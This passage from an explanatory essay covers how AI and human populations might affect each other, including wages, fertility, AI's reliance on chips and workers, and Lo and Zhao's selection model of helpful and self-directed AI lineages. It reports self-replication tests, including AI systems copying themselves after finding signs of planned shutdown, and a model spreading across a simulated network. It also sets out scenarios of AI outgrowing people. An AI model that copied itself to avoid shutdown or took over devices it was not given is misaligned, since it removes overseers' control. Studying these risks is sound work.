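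Stable or rising wages would not rule out a later collapse. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation at first raises wages, because the tasks that only people can do become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, machines eventually become able to do all of them, and wages collapse shortly before that point. If there is no such limit, and automation proceeds slowly enough, wages can keep rising. Early wage data would look much the same in both cases.

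We also can't tell from job losses how many resources people have lost. A young programmer who can't find work may move back in with parents who own shares in Nvidia. To find out whether AI is displacing people in this sense, researchers would have to measure how much households can buy with all their income, including dividends and benefits, and particularly how much food, housing and energy.

### From lower income to fewer people

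Even a large fall in income would not necessarily reduce the number of people, since births have fallen as incomes have risen. Most people in Niger and Chad live on a few dollars a day, yet both populations are growing by about 3 per cent a year. If AI reduced incomes in rich countries to that level, births there could rise or fall.

Incomes too low to buy food would certainly raise deaths, but a sudden loss of income can also do harm at much higher levels. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's output fell by about 40 per cent. Fertility dropped from about 1.9 births per woman in 1990 to about 1.2 in 1999, and male life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Russians in 1999 were still several times richer than people in Niger are now. Births may therefore depend more on how far income falls below what people are used to than on its absolute level.

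Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that the human population could decline without anyone starving. Parents might have fewer children because they couldn't afford to give more of them the space, schooling and prospects they wanted. Housing would be the most likely cause if AI drove up the price of land, since a family needs more room for each child even if entertainment and medical advice become cheap.

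But AI could also remove one of the main reasons for having a small family, the high return on schooling. If nobody could earn much by working, an expensive education would lose much of its appeal, and parents with a secure income might have more children instead. They would be more likely to do so if the state paid an allowance for every child rather than a fixed sum to each household.

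## What humans and AI systems need from each other

If AI made it impossible for most people to earn a living, it could also lose the electricians, chip engineers and lorry drivers who keep it running. How much this protects people depends on how much of their work machines can take over and how much people come to rely on machines.

### What keeps an AI population running

Chips are the hardest of AI's needs to meet without people. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that one dominant company provides the chips for the most capable systems, another manufactures them, and others supply the equipment for its factories. Nvidia is the provider, and the manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, which employs more than 80,000 people. TSMC's best factories rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with around 100,000 parts. Robots already carry nearly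 all the silicon discs around these factories, but people still install and repair the equipment and work out why a batch has failed.

Software does most of the minute-by-minute work of balancing an electricity grid, and drones inspect many of the lines, but people still repair storm damage by hand. About 50,000 workers helped restore power in the United States after Hurricane Helene in 2024. Data centres have generators for such emergencies, but they often store only enough diesel for a day or two, after which a driver has to bring more. Building a data centre can take a thousand or more builders, electricians and pipefitters, and running it then takes perhaps one or two hundred people. Robots place solar panels on some sites and mark out floors on others, but people do nearly all the wiring and plumbing.

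Software can restart a program after a hardware fault, but it can't mend a broken chip. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to step in substantially only three times. Faulty chips and their memory caused 220 of the interruptions. If each had meant a dead chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 per cent of these chips a year, and without replacements half would have failed in a little over seven years. Many of the chips probably worked again after a restart, so the true loss was lower, though pumps, cables and power supplies fail too.

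An AI population also needs money and legal permission. Its money comes from customers and investors, and agents now handle some of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that people increasingly entrusted agents with tasks such as transferring assets. An AI system can't legally own a bank account, so the money belongs to a person or a company. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because any program with the right key can spend it.

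AI systems depend on officials and lawyers for permission to operate, and they can withdraw it quickly. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The order covered about 96 per cent of the world's people.

Machines have taken over much more of the work of building AI software. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects that if models learned to design and train their successors unaided, progress would depend almost entirely on available computing power, and engineers would move to oversight and checking.

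People would still have to supply that computing power. In 2024, the world had about 3.6 billion working people and about 4.7 million industrial robots, most of them fixed in one place to weld or lift. TSMC's engineers also need food, homes and schools for their children, so AI currently depends on most of the human economy, not just the technology industry.

### Tests of self-copying

Researchers have studied copying more than any other part of self-maintenance. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 32 AI systems to set up a running copy of themselves on another device they could access. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. The team mainly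 used openly available models because a copied agent that relied on a closed model, such as OpenAI's, would stop working as soon as the company switched off its server.

RepliBench, a test from the AI Security Institute, covers more of what a system would need to spread across the internet. Success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. According to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The tests used simplified settings, and the institute adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could spread in the real world, or that it would try.

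*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counts Pan's results as weak evidence that AI can replicate on its own and RepliBench as weak evidence that it can't. It calls the overall case "speculative" because the two studies point in opposite directions, and adds that neither showed a system repeatedly copying itself past realistic obstacles. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and the field changes quickly.

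The studies also differ on whether AI systems copy themselves unasked. Pan and colleagues describe systems that did so during an unrelated task, after finding signs that someone meant to shut them down. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts. Both reports can be right, because Pan's team set up the situation to see what would happen. Müller and colleagues cite the Pan study as a sign that uncontrolled evolution may be near, but it is better evidence that AI systems can copy themselves than that they tend to.

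In the newest result, from Anthropic, an open model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight machines of a simulated network in four out of five trials (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). Smaller models managed many of the steps but could not complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026, which could soon allow AI to spread through cheap household devices. Such a population would grow slowly, doubling every few days, but switching off one data centre would not stop it.

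*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objects that the researchers started the programs themselves, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. He is right that this was far from an escape. But the task was still harder than copying one file, and the finding that models are getting better at it doesn't depend on the missing passwords.

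Nolan also reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at one part of the task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. This matters for evolution because notes can vary and later copies can inherit them, whereas exact copies of weights have nothing new to pass on.

### From copies to a lasting population

A line of copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one successful copy before somebody deletes it. If copying takes five steps and each step works 60 per cent of the time, about one attempt in thirteen succeeds. A program that made 26 attempts before deletion would then leave about two copies on average, and its line would grow, while one that made five attempts would leave about 0.4, and its line would die out. A low success rate is therefore not very reassuring if attempts take few resources and are hard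 to notice.

Each new copy of a self-replicating program occupies a machine that people have already built. If ten million badly secured devices existed, a program that doubled every three days could fill them in about 70 days. After that it could grow only as fast as people bought more. If a fifth of the devices failed each year and nobody replaced them, about a tenth would be left after ten years. Lo and Zhao measure AI populations in computing power. By that measure, the program would never have added anything to the world's total, because it would only have taken over devices that belonged to someone else.

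Computer viruses have persisted for decades on machines that people build and maintain. To last without people, an AI population would also have to mine and refine materials, make chips, generate power and replace its own robots. Tests have shown models copying themselves and, less reliably, keeping access to machines, but no test has come close to showing that AI systems can replace the machines they run on.

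### What people need from AI

The human population evidently did not need chatbots to reach its current size. The United Nations estimates that it passed 8 billion on 15 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

People already rely on older kinds of machine learning, which filter spam, flag stolen bank cards and recommend routes to drivers. If all these systems stopped tonight, email would be nearly unusable for a while and banks would have to block or check many more payments. Supplies of water, food and electricity would mostly continue. The AI Security Institute reports that AI agents are increasingly part of critical infrastructure, so that could change.

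In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The outage had nothing to do with AI, but it shows what can happen when software that many services share fails. Most services recovered within days, partly because staff could use paper and telephones while technicians repaired the machines. Recovery would be harder if the staff who knew the older methods had retired.

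There is some evidence that people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when AI does the work. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before they started using AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they later examined without it. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than AI use may explain part of the drop.

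In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse in a later exam than pupils who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. So whether people lose skills depends partly on how companies design their products and on whether people still practise without them. Airlines have long made pilots practise manual flying so that they keep the skill.

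Some people also depend on AI emotionally. In the AI Security Institute's survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year; 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. When the companion app CharacterAI went down, negative posts in an online forum for its users rose sharply, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal.

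### Companions and births

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, calls technology of this kind artificial intimacy. His 2021 book *Artificial Intimacy* covers virtual friends, digital lovers and matchmaking algorithms. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024), he speculates that everyday dealings with AI could alter human evolution by affecting friendship and the choice of partners, among other things. An AI partner might take up time and affection that would otherwise have gone into a relationship that produced children.

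Nobody has yet shown that AI companions reduce births. Fertility in England and Wales fell from about 1.9 children per woman in 2010 to about 1.5 in 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot. Even if the 4 per cent who now use AI daily for emotional purposes had no children, and would otherwise have had as many as everyone else, fertility would fall only from 1.41 to about 1.35. But if AI companions led half of all adults to have a fifth fewer children, fertility would fall by a tenth, to about 1.27.

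AI can also lead to births. A 2023 Pew survey found that about one in ten American adults with a partner met that partner through a dating site or app, and many of these services use algorithms to suggest matches. In 2025, doctors at Columbia University reported a pregnancy after an AI system found a few usable sperm cells in a sample from a man who seemed to have none. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening might not have had children anyway, or might gain the confidence to look for a partner. To learn how chatbots affect births, researchers would need to follow users and similar non-users for years and count their children.

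If AI companions reduced births, selection would favour people whose inherited temperament made them prefer human partners. But this would take many generations, while companies could redesign their products every few months.

### Mutualism, commensalism and parasitism

Biologists classify close relations between species by who gains and who loses:

| Relation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | Both sides gain | Bees feed on nectar and pollinate the flowers |
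| Commensalism | One side gains and the other is unaffected | Barnacles ride on a whale |
| Parasitism | One side gains and the other loses | A tapeworm lives in a dog's gut |

In terms of fitness, the relationship between people and AI is currently closest to commensalism. People are rapidly increasing AI's computing power, but AI has had no clear effect on the size of the human population.

Much of the relationship between humans and AI systems looks like mutualism if it is judged by welfare. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who worked with AI found 29 per cent more breast cancers than those who worked without it. Early treatment may give a sixty-year-old woman many more years of life, but she will not have more children as a result.

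Some cases are closer to parasitism. A program that spread through television boxes would use their owners' electricity and give nothing back. A companion app that kept a lonely user from meeting anyone might also be parasitic, if its popularity paid for more chips. When a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners, the criminal lives at their expense more than the chatbot does.

Whether two partners benefit from each other can change with their environment. Many plants give sugar to fungi in their roots and receive phosphorus in return. In heavily fertilised soil, a plant can get phosphorus by itself and may grow better without the fungi. AI systems might likewise stop benefiting from people if robots could do people's work more cheaply.

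Gaining from the other side is also different from depending on it. People gain from AI but could live without it, as they did until recently, whereas AI would die out without people.

### Do parasites spare their hosts?

Boudry argues that even feral AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because parasites rarely kill off their host species and predators rarely eat all their prey. This is partly because a parasite has trouble spreading once its hosts are rare, and partly because hosts and parasites both evolve. In 1950, Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits. The virus killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, and by one common estimate their numbers fell from 600 million to 100 million in two years. Milder strains soon became common because the rabbits they infected lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to spread them. The rabbits also evolved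 resistance, and their numbers partly recovered.

There are serious exceptions. A fungus that attacks the skin of amphibians has contributed to the decline of at least 501 species and the probable extinction of 90, according to a 2019 assessment by Ben Scheele and colleagues. It can do this because it infects many species and does not depend on the vulnerable ones. Hardy frogs keep it alive in a pond, so it goes on infecting a vulnerable species down to the last few animals.

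In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) discusses a parasite that is closer to AI in one respect, because it came from its own host. A tumour in Tasmanian devils became able to spread between animals and now evolves as its own lineage. Devils catch it when they bite one another, often during mating. They still seek each other out when few are left, so a falling population does less to stop the disease. It has killed most of the devils in many areas, but the species survives.

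Boudry's rule therefore holds best when a parasite depends on one host and spreads poorly once that host is rare. Today's AI meets the first condition because only humans can make its chips. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI population that depends entirely on human help can't eliminate people without endangering itself. But parasites don't hold back out of foresight, and chips can run for years after the last factory closes. If AI systems harmed people, the consequences might reach those systems too late for either side to recover. If AI learned to maintain itself, it would be more like the fungus, because it could survive as people became rare.

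Boudry himself mentions an exception, which is that human hunters helped drive several large animals to extinction near the end of the last ice age. He explains this as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and "large and dumb animals", whereas feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI on our side.

Intelligence surely helped the hunters, though scientists still argue about how much of the damage was due to a changing climate. The hunters could also live on rabbits, fish and plants when mammoths were scarce, so their numbers didn't fall along with their prey. And mammoths bred slowly. If a herd can grow by at most 4 per cent a year and hunters kill 5 per cent, even a million animals will be gone in under 1,400 years. Humans breed slowly too, and self-maintaining AI could get by without them, so the case people worry about is closer to this exception than to the rule.

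Boudry's remaining argument is the hope that friendly AI would defend us. Our situation would then differ from that of mammoths, which had no such ally. But the defenders would have to stay loyal and have enough computing power, and we can't tell from the history of parasites whether they would.

### Becoming one reproducing unit

Some partners become so dependent on each other that they reproduce as one. More than 1.5 billion years ago, one microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply energy in nearly every cell of our bodies. Biologists call such a merger an evolutionary transition in individuality, because natural selection starts to act on the pair as a single individual.

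Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that people and AI could go through such a transition without anyone putting computers into human cells. Parents would copy the contents of their personal AI devices, which had adapted to them over the years, to a new device for each child. If a law or custom made everyone do this, each person and their AI would form a pair that met Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection: pairs would differ, children's pairs would resemble their parents', and some pairs would have more children than others.

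Rainey supports this with an experiment on bacteria. Sixty small communities each began with equal numbers of red and green cells, which together looked yellow. Green cells grew faster. At the end of each round, the researchers discarded half of the communities and let each of the others found two new ones. Green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds when the researchers chose the survivors at random, but the mixture lasted when they kept the yellowest communities. The cells had no tendency to cooperate, but a rule imposed from outside made each community survive or die as a whole. Rainey calls such a rule a scaffold and expects partners under one to evolve ways of staying together that eventually make it unnecessary.

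The experiment shows that selection on pairs can overcome selection within them, but not that people would obey such a rule for centuries. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue in which Rainey's paper appeared, places the paper in a more speculative line of research. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups might alter what parents pass on in order to control people's behaviour.

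Inheritance is the main obstacle to selection favouring human-AI pairs. *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model* explains that selection can favour a pair of microbes over free-living ones if the partners pass to offspring together more often than they would by chance. At present, a child's chatbot has the same weights as the neighbours', and only saved notes and settings could make it more like the parents'. Those would have to survive many upgrades. If a family replaced its AI every year and each change preserved 90 per cent of what made it distinctive, only about 4 per cent would be left after thirty years, compared with about 74 per cent if each change preserved 99 per cent.

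Rainey and Hochberg revisit the idea for the age of large language models in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of such a change in AI's influence on partner choice and careers, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. People might eventually provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information. Hochberg says this need not be threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy.

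In his 2026 paper, Rainey separates three routes by what each side inherits:

- AI systems that don't reproduce could still shape which people have children. Only humans would pass on traits to offspring, so the pair would not be a full evolutionary individual.
- AI lineages that reproduce by themselves could form partnerships with people. The two would need some way to stay together across generations, and to deal with conflicts of interest.
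- Families could hand down AI along with everything else a child needs to grow up, as in the 2023 proposal. Rainey considers this the clearest route to a new individual.

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* also requires that the parts lose the ability to reproduce independently before a transition is complete. People who could still raise children without AI would not meet this requirement. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a pair could count as an evolutionary individual without being a cognitive individual, or single mind.

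If humans and AI reproduced as a unit, it would no longer make sense to ask which was fitter. A human cell can contain hundreds of mitochondria and only one nucleus, but that doesn't mean the mitochondria have out-competed the nucleus. Human–AI pairs would compete with each other and with people who lived without AI, and those people could still die out.

One partner in the pair could still control the other. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, while the nucleus has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and regulates most of what the cell does. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the pair would favour whatever arrangement left the most descendants.

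He also describes a version that wouldn't have to wait for children to grow up. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to start a new company much like the old one. Companies whose copies did well would become more common, and they would tend to hire and keep people who followed the AI's instructions. Because these companies would recruit people instead of raising them, they could keep multiplying while the human population shrank, as long as enough people applied for the jobs.

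## A model in which AI depends on human help

Butler expected machines to be as kind to people as people are to their farm animals, because the machines would depend on human help. In his letter to The Press, he wrote that people would have to feed the machines, deliver their young, set them "right when they are sick" and turn their dead into new machines. He thought this dependence would be complete only until machines had reproductive organs of their own, and that it was in people's interest to give them some.

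In their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao build a model to test Butler's claim. They suppose that AI systems need people to recover from disasters, and ask whether natural selection among AI lineages would then favour behaviour that benefits people. Lineages in the model differ in how often they help, and the ones with the highest long-run growth rate come to dominate the population. The model does not include gratitude or planning by the AI systems.

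### Shocks, rescue and the cost of helping

The individuals in the model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. In every AI generation, an instance is either helpful, spending part of what it earns on a service to people such as public health or infrastructure maintenance, or self-directed, putting everything into producing more instances. All members of a lineage inherit the same probability of helping, so if that probability is 0.2, a fifth of the lineage helps in any one generation.

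Most generations are normal, and in these a helpful instance leaves fewer offspring than a self-directed one, by a fraction c. But with probability p, a shock hits every instance at once, such as a flaw in shared weights, a failure of the energy supply or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, an instance can leave offspring only if something restores it. AI self-maintenance provides some of this restoration, and people provide the rest.

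People try to rescue the instances that have helped them, but they make mistakes. They rescue a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so their targeting is perfect when s is 1 and no better than chance when s is 1/2.

Suppose that the probability of a shock is 0.02, helping costs 10 per cent, targeting is perfect and AI has no self-maintenance. Suppose also that a self-directed instance leaves 1.5 offspring in a normal generation and that a rescued instance leaves one after a shock. Here is how five lineages would do over 100 generations, two of them with shocks:

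| Share of instances that help | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor in a shock | Final size relative to the 20% lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0 | Extinct |
| 10% | 1.485 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.425 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1 | 0.006 |

The lineage whose instances are all self-directed grows fastest until the first shock destroys it. The lineage whose instances all help survives both shocks intact, but it grows so much more slowly in the other 98 generations that it ends up 1/168 the size of the lineage in which a fifth of instances help.

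Helping works like insurance here. It reduces the 20 per cent lineage's growth by 2 per cent in each normal generation, but lets a fifth of the lineage survive a shock. The reasoning is the same as in the example of wet and dry years.

### The formula for the favoured share

Lo and Zhao derive the share of helpful behaviour with the highest long-run growth rate. If people offer rescue after shocks and no other reward, and their targeting is better than chance, it is:

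Favoured share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)x/(2s − 1)

Here x is AI self-maintenance divided by human restoration capacity, each measured by the number of offspring it allows an instance to leave after a shock. The favoured share is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives a number above 1.

Lo and Zhao call p/c the hedge, the value of helping as insurance. It is high when shocks are common and the premium is low. In the example above, it is 0.02/0.10, or 0.20, and the other two terms are zero.

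The middle term, leakage, covers rescues that go by mistake to self-directed instances, which get some of the insurance without helping people. If targeting accuracy in the example falls from 100 to 95 per cent, the favoured share drops from 0.20 to about 0.15, and at 90 per cent it is about 0.08. Below roughly 86 per cent, selection favours no help, even though AI still depends completely on people.

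The last term, substitution, covers what AI can do for itself. With perfect targeting, the favoured share is about 0.10 when self-maintenance is a tenth of human restoration capacity, and zero when self-maintenance is about a fifth. In this example, helpful behaviour would therefore disappear long before machines could maintain themselves as well as people maintain them. The incentive to help would also end much sooner than the dependence Butler described, which he expected to last until machines could reproduce.

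The formula also implies that anything that makes shared failures rarer, such as better backups or more varied hardware, reduces the reason to help. If the probability of a shock fell from 0.02 to 0.01, the favoured share could not exceed 0.10, however well people targeted their rescues.

Direct rewards in normal generations are much more powerful than rescue. Suppose people give extra computing power to the instances they judge to be helpful. If they always judge correctly, a reward worth 10 per cent of normal earnings covers the cost of helping, and selection then favours lineages that help all the time. At 90 per cent accuracy, the reward has to be 12.5 per cent, because some of it goes to the wrong instances. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that helping relatives spreads if the benefit, multiplied by how closely the helper and recipient are related,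 exceeds the cost. In Lo and Zhao's version, 2s − 1 takes the place of relatedness, where s is the accuracy of people's judgements.

Companies already reward AI in roughly this way, since they spend more on models that customers pay for. But customers pay for what helps them, even if it harms other people. A system that writes excellent advertisements for a fraudulent investment scheme is rewarded too, so a system can have high accuracy in the market's sense but low accuracy in Lo and Zhao's.

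### Why being needed is not enough

If targeting is no better than chance, the favoured share is zero, however badly AI needs people. Suppose two lineages both rely on human engineers. One always helps people, which lowers its fitness by 10 per cent, and its work makes them richer. They use the money to build data centres and train repair crews, which serve both lineages equally. After ten normal generations, the ratio of the helpful lineage's size to the other's has fallen to 35 per cent of its starting value. Both lineages are better off than they would have been without the help, but the one that didn't help gained more.

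Butler's argument doesn't account for competition between machine lineages. He reasoned that machines as a whole would suffer if people disappeared, which is true in the model. But selection depends on differences between lineages, so a benefit that all of them share gives none of them an advantage.

His own comparison with farm animals illustrates the problem. People rely on hens for eggs, yet most laying hens have lived in cramped cages, because a farmer who gave them more room paid the whole cost and could not charge more for an ordinary egg. The hens could not choose which farmer to supply. Conditions improved where shoppers paid extra for free-range eggs or governments banned the cages. People in Lo and Zhao's model are in the hens' position, except that they can choose whom to supply, and their safety depends on using that choice.

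### How the incentive wears away

Even if selection favours some help at first, Lo and Zhao identify three ways in which it could later stop doing so.

A lineage could invest in maintaining itself, for example by spending its earnings on repair robots and spare chips. This investment competes with helping people, since both give up growth in normal times for protection in a shock. Selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same loss of growth. In the example, the favoured lineage gives up 2 per cent of its growth to help people. Once self-maintenance gives more protection, the favoured lineage puts the same 2 per cent into that and nothing into helping. Selection would favour the full 2 per cent for helping until the switch, so people watching the lineage would see no gradual decline in helpfulness to warn them.

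Growth in AI numbers can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a limited number of machines after a shock, each instance's share of that capacity falls as the AI population grows. Suppose self-maintenance begins at 1 per cent of the human restoration capacity available to each instance, which gives a favoured share of 0.19. A twentyfold increase in the AI population is then enough to reduce the favoured share to zero. If the population grew as fast as AI computing power did in 2026, 2.6-fold a year, this would take a little over three years.

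The loss of helpful behaviour would be permanent if AI could keep growing without human help, because its numbers would eventually stay above the level at which helping is worthwhile. If it couldn't, shocks would keep reducing its numbers, and in Lo and Zhao's simulations helpful behaviour returns each time this happens. The argument also assumes that each rescue helps only one instance, as when a technician replaces a dead chip. But a software patch can help every copy of a model at once, so a larger AI population doesn't necessarily mean less help for each instance.

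The remaining danger comes from humans, who can leave it to others to judge whether an AI system really benefits people. Judging takes time and money, but everyone enjoys the results. Lo and Zhao divide people into two inherited types. One type spends time and money to target its help carefully, and the other rescues AI systems at random. If both types benefit equally from helpful AI, the careful type always grows more slowly and its share of the population falls towards zero. In the running example, unless more than 71 per cent of people target carefully, selection favours AI that gives no help, even if the careful people never make a mistake.

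Careful targeting can survive if the people who do it keep part of the benefit, as a company does when it tests suppliers and gets better service. But it spreads only if a critical mass of people already do it. Careful targeting then brings out more helpful AI, which makes careful targeting more rewarding, until everyone does it. With fewer people, the rewards shrink and the practice dies out. The critical mass is smaller when AI has more influence on people's lives, because there is more to gain from helpful systems. Rapid growth in AI could therefore let careful targeting spread where it would have died out under slow growth.

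### Some help, but too little

A lineage that helps a fifth of the time spends the other four fifths serving itself. To find out whether people could survive this, Lo and Zhao add an equation for the human population:

Human growth rate = g + E × (f × b − (1 − f) × d)

Here g is the human growth rate without AI, and f is the share of AI behaviour that is helpful. Helpful behaviour raises the human growth rate by b, and self-directed behaviour lowers it by d. Both effects depend on exposure, E, which rises with the number of AI instances per person.

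The human population can keep growing, however common AI becomes, if f is above a threshold:

Required share = (d − g/E_max) / (b + d)

E_max is the highest level exposure can reach. Lo and Zhao prove that the number of people tends to zero if f is below the required share and AI could outgrow people without human help.

Suppose that the human population would grow at a rate of 0.2 per human generation without AI. At full exposure, set to 1, completely helpful AI would add 0.5 to this rate and completely self-directed AI would subtract 0.5. The required helpful share is then (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.3. If shocks, costs and targeting are as before and self-maintenance is 5 per cent of human restoration capacity, selection favours a helpful share of about 0.15.

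Under these conditions, people would die out, although helpful behaviour would always persist. At full exposure, the human growth rate would be 0.2 + 0.075 − 0.425, or −0.15, a loss of about 14 per cent of the population every generation. The population would keep growing until exposure passed about 0.57, so for a long time the only sign of trouble would be a falling growth rate.

Targeting is already perfect in this example, so improving it couldn't save people. Complete dependence wouldn't produce enough help either, because rescue alone can never sustain a share above p/c, which is 0.20. But if people gave helpful instances a modest direct reward, a bonus of 5 per cent of normal earnings, the favoured share would rise to about 0.35, above the threshold.

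### Two runs that differed only in luck

In the model described so far, human restoration capacity does not depend on population size. In their simulations, Lo and Zhao let it rise and fall with the human population. A growing population can then rescue more machines, which makes helping more worthwhile, and the additional help lets the population grow further. The reverse happens when the population shrinks.

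The model uses a shock probability of 0.10, a cost of 0.20, a targeting accuracy of 98 per cent and a required share of 0.32. With these values, the favoured share passes the required share once human restoration capacity is about six times AI self-maintenance. People start with less capacity than that, so there is too little help at first. The human population still grows, because AI is scarce and does little harm. The outcome depends on whether people reach the necessary capacity before AI becomes abundant.

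In one run, five shocks struck in the first human generation and kept the AI population small. The helpful share passed the requirement in the fourth human generation, and the human population grew without limit from then on. Another run had the same settings and starting numbers but only one shock in the first human generation. AI grew faster, and the human population began to shrink before it had enough capacity. The favoured share of helpful behaviour then fell to zero, and the human population declined toward zero.

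Lo and Zhao repeated this with 1,000 random sequences of shocks, and people won the race within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. The settings are illustrative, so this figure does not estimate humanity's actual chances. But in this model, two worlds with identical technology and policies can end in opposite ways, depending on when disasters strike.

The results are very different if AI cannot maintain itself at all. In a third simulation, targeting accuracy was only 80 per cent and the helpful share stayed at 0.20, well below the requirement. The human population shrank as AI spread. With fewer people to restore machines, each shock cut deeper into the AI population until it collapsed. The human population then recovered, and once it was large again, AI began to regrow.

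Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions the number of people cannot tend to zero. If human help ever stopped completely, the next shock would wipe out the AI population. With a shock probability of 0.02 in each AI generation and 120 AI generations in a human one, the chance of this happening within one human generation is 91 per cent.

This result is the strongest support the model gives Butler, and it depends on his own condition that machines cannot yet maintain their kind without us. It is still much less than he promised. The proof rules out a steady decline to zero, but it allows human numbers to repeatedly fall so low that a real population might die out. The decline stops because the AI population has collapsed, not because anyone in the model acts out of kindness.

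### How easily enough help arises

Nobody knows realistic values for most of these quantities. Lo and Zhao therefore drew 400,000 combinations at random from wide ranges, such as a shock probability between 0.1 and 5 per cent and a cost between 2 and 50 per cent. They assumed no self-maintenance and counted how often selection favoured enough help for human survival:

| Assumptions | Combinations with enough help |
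|---|---|
| Original ranges | 2.4% |
| More accurate targeting | 10.4% |
| More frequent shocks (1 to 10 per cent) | 11.9% |
| Cheaper help (0.5 to 5 per cent) | 20.1% |
| Original ranges, with a reward of 20 per cent of normal earnings | 36.4% |
| More accurate targeting, frequent shocks, cheap help and a low required share together | 99.7% |

These percentages are useful mainly for comparing rows. They depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities of survival. No single improvement to the rescue system makes enough help likely, and rewarding help in normal times has a larger effect than any of them. Lo and Zhao found that raising self-maintenance to a tenth of human restoration capacity removed all helpful behaviour in 95 per cent of the original combinations.

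Assuming that the instances of a lineage act independently makes the results particularly favourable to humans. If all instances acted alike in each generation, selection would favour either constant help or none. In the running example, it would favour no help once self-maintenance exceeded 0.6 per cent of human restoration capacity, compared with about 20 per cent when instances act independently. Real lineages probably lie somewhere between these extremes.

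### What the model takes for granted

The most alarming results depend on Lo and Zhao's assumption that self-directed AI harms people, which they build in by requiring d to be positive. If d were zero, the required share would be below zero, and people would survive whatever AI did. The model shows what would follow if self-directed AI reduced human births or raised deaths. Evidence that it would do so has to come from elsewhere, such as studies of land, energy and wages.

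The outcome also depends on the form of the harm. In the Lotka-Volterra competition equations, a shrinking human population leaves more room for each remaining person, which slows the decline, whereas in Lo and Zhao's equation it leaves more AI instances per person, which speeds up the decline. Competition for farmland would work more like the Lotka-Volterra equations. Harm to each person that grows in proportion to the number of AI systems, as harm from fraud or manipulation might, would work more like Lo and Zhao's. Neither population in their model has a carrying capacity, although a real planet could not support unlimited growth in both.

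Their human equation also assumes that helpful AI makes the population grow. Better health, wealth and schooling have tended to go with smaller families, so an AI that improved all three might add very little to human numbers. The equation also assumes that the population would grow without AI. If fertility is already below replacement, g will turn negative once the momentum of earlier births runs out. With g at −0.1 in the example above, the required share would be 0.6 at full exposure, so AI systems would have to spend most of their effort helping people just to offset a decline that AI did not cause.

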